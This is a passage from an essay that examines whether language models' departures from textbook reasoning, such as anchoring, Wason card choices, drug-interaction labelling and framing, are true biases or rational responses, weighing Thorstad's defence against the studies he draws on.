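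The disease question probably fails this requirement. Suppose two models would each move their estimates by 40% of the gap between the anchors when unsure. If only one has learned that the disease affects 12% of people, it may answer 12% both times and score 0, while the other scores 0.4. For the first model, λᵢ is close to zero, so the question measures its knowledge more than its susceptibility to anchors. An invented disease would remove this difference because neither model could have learned how common it is.

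A test would need many questions on different subjects to support a claim about anchoring in general. Models that shifted more on some questions would also have to shift more on the others and in practical tasks. The evidence so far is discouraging, since two large benchmarks ranked the same eight models on anchoring in almost unrelated orders. To call the effect human-like, researchers would also have to give people the same questions under similar conditions.

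Sühr and colleagues' objection to using human tests on models is stronger for personality than for bias. A personality score has little meaning without the human population used to calibrate it. But an arbitrary number should not change anyone's estimate of how common a disease is, so an anchoring question can reveal a model's error without human data. The objection still applies to broader claims, such as that the model anchors for the same reasons as people or will anchor on other tasks.

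A test designed for AI could also use methods that are impossible with people. Sühr and colleagues suggest using training to control what models know. A researcher could train copies of one model on different numbers of documents about an invented disease, then measure how the effect of a random number changes as the model learns more. This would separate anchoring from ignorance better than any comparison between existing models, but the result would describe only that model. Generalising to others would require a representative sample of models, and Sühr and colleagues consider it an open question what would count as one. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few base models.

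## When a departure from the textbook answer is not a mistake

Researchers can record a model's answers accurately and still be wrong to call them biased, because they may have picked the wrong norm or overlooked a sensible reading of the question. Psychologists have argued for decades about the same problem in studies of people. In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer, a prominent critic of Tversky and Kahneman, objected that they judged people by standards that were too narrow.

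David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises the same objection to studies of language models in *Cognitive bias in large language models: A vindicatory approach*. Thorstad examines three reported biases and argues that none is clearly a mistake. According to a 2024 post on the university's website, an earlier version also discussed a framing effect, which Thorstad accepted as a real fault.

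### Rational within limits

Thorstad's approach draws on *bounded rationality*, a term Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for the idea that what is rational for someone depends on their limits. Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* compares thinking with travel. Walking from Oxford to London may be irrational even if you can do it, because the train saves so much time. Similarly, a long calculation may take more time and effort than its result is worth, and a shortcut that sometimes breaks a rule of probability may be the rational method. That depends on how well the shortcut works on the problems its user usually faces, so a failure in the laboratory does not by itself show that using it is irrational.

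A shortcut can even be more accurate than a method without bias. In statistics, "bias" means the average error of an estimate, and

average squared error = bias² + variance

A biased method can have a smaller average squared error than an unbiased one. If an unbiased method's estimates have a standard deviation of 10, its average squared error is 100. A method whose estimates are on average 4 too high, with a standard deviation of 5, has an average squared error of 4² + 5² = 41.

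Talboy and Fuller considered Gigerenzer's view that shortcuts are often useful and rejected a proposal to deliberately build them into algorithms. They point out that someone who ignores base rates in medicine may reach a wrong diagnosis and order harmful treatment. They think relying on faulty information is equally damaging whether a person or a machine does it.

### A bias by comparison with people

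Many philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to language models, since a model may have no consciousness, will or understanding of norms. Thorstad avoids this problem with a *surrogate* definition, under which a model has a cognitive bias if it does something that would be a cognitive bias in a person. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men and later recalled it as having more women than men. If that is a bias in people, then under Thorstad's definition a model that makes the same claim about the same list has it too.

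The definition suits a debate about whether models share human biases. It also means that a reason that excuses people for departing from the textbook answer should excuse models too. Thorstad adds that if models were subject to very different norms, looking for human biases would be a poor way to find their faults.

However, the definition doesn't specify which person to compare the model with, and bounded rationality makes this important. In Thorstad's account of it, being able to think longer and harder can make it rational to do so. Guessing at the cab problem may be a sensible way for a person to save effort, but it is harder to justify for a model that could do the calculation in a few lines of text, even if both give the same answer. The model should therefore be compared with a person who has its information and abilities, but nobody can run an experiment on such a person.

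### Why the "wrong" card may be the better choice

Thorstad's first case is Wason's card task. People see cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number behind it. The logically correct choice is A and 7. In early studies, about 4% of people chose those two cards, while 46% chose A and 4.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that the usual choice is reasonable if people treat the task as a scientific experiment. On this view, the four cards are a sample from a larger set, and the aim is to find out whether vowels and even numbers go together. The best card to turn is the one expected to reduce uncertainty most.

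Suppose, to simplify, that 10% of all cards have a vowel and 20% have an even number. Suppose also that either the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated, with both equally likely at first. If the rule holds, half of the even-numbered cards have a vowel on the other side. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 10% do, so turning over the 4 is quite informative. The 7 never has a vowel behind it if the rule holds, and has one only 10% of the time if it doesn't. Finding a vowel there would disprove the rule, but the most likely result is a consonant, which is only weak evidence for the rule.

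Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ P log₂ P

where the sum is over the two possibilities. It starts at 1 bit. The table gives the average reduction in H from turning over each card, for the example above and for letters and digits drawn at random, where 19% of letters are vowels and 50% of digits are even:

| Card | Vowels 10%, even numbers 20% | Vowels 19%, even numbers 50% |
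|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two most informative cards are A and 4, the popular choice, in the first column, and A and 7, the logical choice, in the second. The defence therefore depends on both properties being rare, or on people assuming that they are. Thorstad cites research suggesting that people do, and should, treat most properties as rare when they reason about causes, because there are usually many alternatives. That may be a good habit in general, but even numbers are not rare, since they make up half of all whole numbers.

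Other psychologists disputed the account soon after it appeared. According to *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), a reply to these critics, Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that the account used the wrong norm and didn't fit some of the data. Donald Laming argued that a correct probabilistic analysis agrees with logic. The reply defends the original model but modifies it to fit the disputed data. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't apply when the question is explicitly about the four cards on the table, because whatever is behind the 4 cannot break the rule.

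### Do the models choose the same cards?

Thorstad's evidence about models comes from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether the subject of a problem affects how well people and models apply logic. According to Thorstad, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, chose the logically correct cards no more than about half the time in any version of the card task, and at most 20% of the time in many versions. It also tended to turn over the equivalent of the 4. Thorstad concludes that these choices roughly fit the probabilistic account.

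The expanded version of the study, with five models and new human data, gives this argument less support. People and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would include the equivalent of the 4 half the time. It would also be correct one time in six, or about 17%, so a 20% success rate is close to guessing.

The models also made different errors from people. They chose the equivalent of A and 4 less often than people did, and more often included the equivalent of K. That card is nearly useless on the probabilistic account, as the table shows, and completely useless in logic. The account therefore fits people's choices better than the models'. However, the pattern of errors depended partly on how Lampinen and colleagues converted the models' probabilities into choices. Without one correction, the models' errors were sometimes closer to people's.

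Thorstad also argues that Chinchilla could use the logical reading when it had reason to, because its choices became more logical after "five rounds of pretraining". But the researchers put solved examples in the prompt and did not retrain the model. On a simpler inference test, Chinchilla's answers went from strongly biased to nearly perfect with a few examples, which supports Thorstad's point. Across the tasks as a whole, however, examples improved accuracy only slightly and did not eliminate the influence of the subject matter.

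Thorstad gives a more general reason to think that errors shared by people and models may be rational. If two very different kinds of system give the same unusual answer, both may be responding sensibly to the same problem, since it would be surprising for them to make the same mistake independently. Lampinen and colleagues consider this explanation, but they also suggest that models may have copied mistakes from human-written text, in which case the two did not reach the answer independently. To separate these explanations, they propose changing a model's training data and seeing which features of its training produce the effect.

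### Blank descriptions of drugs

The second case is a test of availability bias. In *Mind the Biases*, Lin and Ng (2023) trained a model to classify the interaction between two drugs described in a sentence. The labels were four types of interaction and "negative", for no interaction. In the dataset, 85.2% of sentences were labeled negative.

They then replaced the medical terms in 100 sentences with "N/A" and asked the model to classify what was left. They reasoned that an unbiased model would have nothing to go on and would choose each of the five labels 20% of the time. Their bias score for a label is the difference between its share of the answers and 20%. For "negative", the results were:

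| Training examples | Bias score | Share of "negative" answers this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% |

Thorstad objects that 20% is the wrong standard. A model that has learned that most pairs of drugs don't interact should use this fact when a description contains no other information. Bayes' rule requires this, and ignoring the fact would be base-rate neglect. The 20% also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If Lin and Ng had merged the four types of interaction into one, the "unbiased" share of negative answers would have risen to 50%.

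Both points are convincing. But Thorstad also says that the model's confidence in "negative" rightly grew with more training data and that, if anything, the model relied too little on what it had learned. The result for 100 examples contradicts this. The share was 97.7%, which is above 85.2%, and it fell by 38 points when the training set became ten times larger. Only the last three rows show a steady rise.

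Comparing any of these shares with 85.2% is also a mistake, because Lin and Ng counted only the model's top answer to each sentence. A model that correctly gave every blanked-out sentence an 85.2% chance of being negative would have "negative" as its top answer every time, for a share of 100%. Compared with 100%, 97.7% is nearly perfect and 72% is low.

But some words remained in the sentences, such as "competes with" in the example that Lin and Ng print, and these may be a clue to the type of interaction. Lin and Ng took 20 sentences from each category, so a model that could still recognise every type would answer "negative" 20% of the time. The right share of "negative" answers could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how much information the remaining words carry. The scores show neither a bias nor the underuse of prior knowledge that Thorstad suggests.

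The model in this experiment was BERT, not GPT-3 as Thorstad says. BERT is a much smaller model from 2018, and Lin and Ng used GPT-3 only to paraphrase sentences for another experiment. A result for a small classifier trained on one task is weak evidence of how a general chatbot judges frequency.

Some evidence suggests that the model has a preference for "negative" that base rates alone can't explain. Lin and Ng also trained the model on 2,000 sentences from each category, repeating some to reach that number. For three of the four types of interaction, its most common error on ordinary test sentences was still to answer "negative". Lin and Ng suggest that this is because negative sentences are more varied. That could also be a reasonable basis for a guess, since an unusual sentence is more likely to belong to a varied category.

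Whether answering "negative" is a mistake depends on what the answer is for, because a reasonable guess can still be a bad answer for a patient. When the description is uninformative, the drugs probably don't interact, but a warning still has higher expected utility if missing an interaction is more than 0.852/0.148 ≈ 5.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Wrong code before a programming task

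The third case concerns anchoring. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tested Codex (an early version of GPT-3 for writing code) and Salesforce's CodeGen on 164 programming problems. Each problem described what the program should do and gave a few examples of correct results. Before the problem, they placed an "anchor", a program with the same name that began with lines from a correct solution and ended with wrong ones. One kind of anchor printed its inputs instead of calculating the answer.

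The anchors made both models less accurate. Between 26% and 44% of Codex's programs included the wrong print command, depending on how much of the correct solution the prompt contained. The models often mixed lines from the anchor with other code instead of copying the whole anchor. Jones and Steinhardt compared this with the way people adjust an estimate too little.

Thorstad replies that the experiment does not show how the models arrived at their answers, so it is not evidence of a process of adjustment. More importantly, using relevant information is not a bias. House buyers sensibly offer more when the asking price is higher, because the price is evidence of the value. To show a bias, a researcher has to show that the anchor is arbitrary or that it influences the answer more than it should. Here the anchor looked like a solution and was partly correct. Thorstad also argues that the models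 had learned mostly from helpful text, which gave them little reason to treat the code as deliberately misleading.

This defence is weakened by the rest of the prompt, which described the task and gave examples of correct results. The anchor's output did not match those examples, so a programmer who checked the code against one of them would see that it was wrong. The anchor had too much influence if a model could solve the problem without it but failed with it. For a model that couldn't solve the problem anyway, borrowing from similar code may have been the best option. Jones and Steinhardt report that average accuracy fell with the anchor, so models must have failed on at least some problems they could otherwise solve.

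The presumption that code in a prompt is helpful also poorly fits how people use these models. Programmers often give a model broken code to fix.

Codex's behavior in another test from the same study is harder to defend. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated, unfinished function before each problem. When that function ended with a command that reports "not implemented", Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and 91.7% of its programs contained the command. The function wasn't evidence about the solution, but it may have been evidence about the file, since a programmer who leaves one function unfinished may leave the next one unfinished too. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that training a model to predict likely text can conflict with what a user wants. Codex's output may be a good prediction of the next lines of code, but it is useless to someone who asked for a working program.

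They also tested GPT-3 on estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi. The prompt first gave a limit, for example that the river is longer than 1,000 miles. The limit was true, so moving an estimate towards it is not necessarily anchoring. However, when GPT-3 changed its estimate, the new one equalled the limit 67% of the time. Those answers were mistakes even though the limit was relevant evidence, because a river longer than 1,000 miles can't be 1,000 miles long.

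### Replies to the defence

One reply is that some questions make clear what counts as a correct answer. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, people and models judged whether arguments were logically valid. From "all students read" and "some people who read are professors", it doesn't follow that some students are professors. It also doesn't follow from "all students read" and "some people who read write essays" that some students write essays, though that conclusion is easier to believe. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

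When someone asks whether an argument is valid, a model that can interpret the question correctly should assess validity, even if the conclusion is believable. Supporters of the probabilistic account can explain the habit of favoring believable conclusions by saying that people usually want to know whether a conclusion is likely to be true, and that believable conclusions are more likely to be true. But if the instructions were clear, Thorstad's claim that Chinchilla can quickly learn the logical reading makes the error harder to excuse.

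Kahneman complained more generally that such defences allow only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West compared the defenders with Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believes that everything is for the best. Thorstad answers that the defence applies case by case and that some biases may well be real. Still, someone with enough freedom to choose the goal, the prior beliefs and the reading of the question can make almost any answer look rational.

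A good defence should therefore predict when the supposed error will disappear. The probabilistic account of the card task does so in principle, since it implies that people should choose the 7 more often when the properties are common. The defence of the drug classifier implies that a model trained mostly on interacting drugs should favour an interaction when the description is blank. The defence of anchoring implies that the earlier code should have no effect when a comment says it is broken. If the effect remained, the presumption of relevance could no longer explain it.

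Two recent models in Jhang's experiment followed a numerical anchor only when it came from a reliable source. The argument that following an anchor can be reasonable is therefore much more convincing for these models than for GPT-3, which repeated numbers that could not be right.

### Biases that remain

Framing effects are the clearest examples of departures that are still mistakes. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 600 people are at risk. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Saying that 400 will die under the first programme describes the same outcome. The models in Talboy and Fuller's first round of tests changed their choice with the wording, and Thorstad conceded in an earlier paper that this effect was both real and undesirable.

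Talboy and Fuller's evidence was limited, but Jones and Steinhardt found the same pattern in GPT-3 across populations of different sizes. With the original probabilities, GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often when the prompt described deaths. When the gamble was more likely to succeed, GPT-3 chose it whether or not the prompt described deaths, so the effect depended on the probability of success.

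"200 will be saved" can be read as "at least 200 will be saved", which might justify a different choice. A tester can rule out this reading by stating both how many people live and how many die, and changing only which comes first. If the choice still changes, no difference in the facts can justify it.

Some results that researchers call framing don't show a framing effect. Lin and Ng reported that softer wording, such as "can cause" instead of "produce", corrected 84.4% of a model's errors about drug interactions. But their published code confirms that they trained one model on the original sentences and another on the softened ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either model would change its answer if someone reworded the question. The softened sentences, which GPT-3 wrote, may have been easier to learn from.

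An option-order effect still counts as a mistake when the tester has shuffled the options and told the model so, because an answer's position is then unrelated to its quality. The conjunction fallacy still counts as a mistake when a model gives a numerical estimate for each statement in a separate session, as in two of Jhang's set-ups, because a model that sees only one statement has no contrast to suggest that "bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Base-rate neglect still counts as a mistake when the problem states all the probabilities it needs and the answer ignores one of them.

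Anchoring, status-quo bias and risk aversion are not necessarily mistakes. To show that anchoring or status-quo bias is a mistake, a tester has to tell the model that the anchor number or status-quo label was chosen at random. Risk aversion is a mistake only if it leads to contradictory choices or conflicts with a goal the user has stated.

Some errors are mistakes under any interpretation. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for a program that would delete only the files that used every item on a list of software packages. Codex was right 90% of the time when the list had one or two packages, but with three or more, at least 80% of its programs would have deleted the wrong files, often because they checked for any one package instead of all of them. Jones and Steinhardt took this as a sign of *attribute substitution*, the human tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked. Checking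 for any one package may well take less computation, but it is still a mistake because the user had specified which files to delete.
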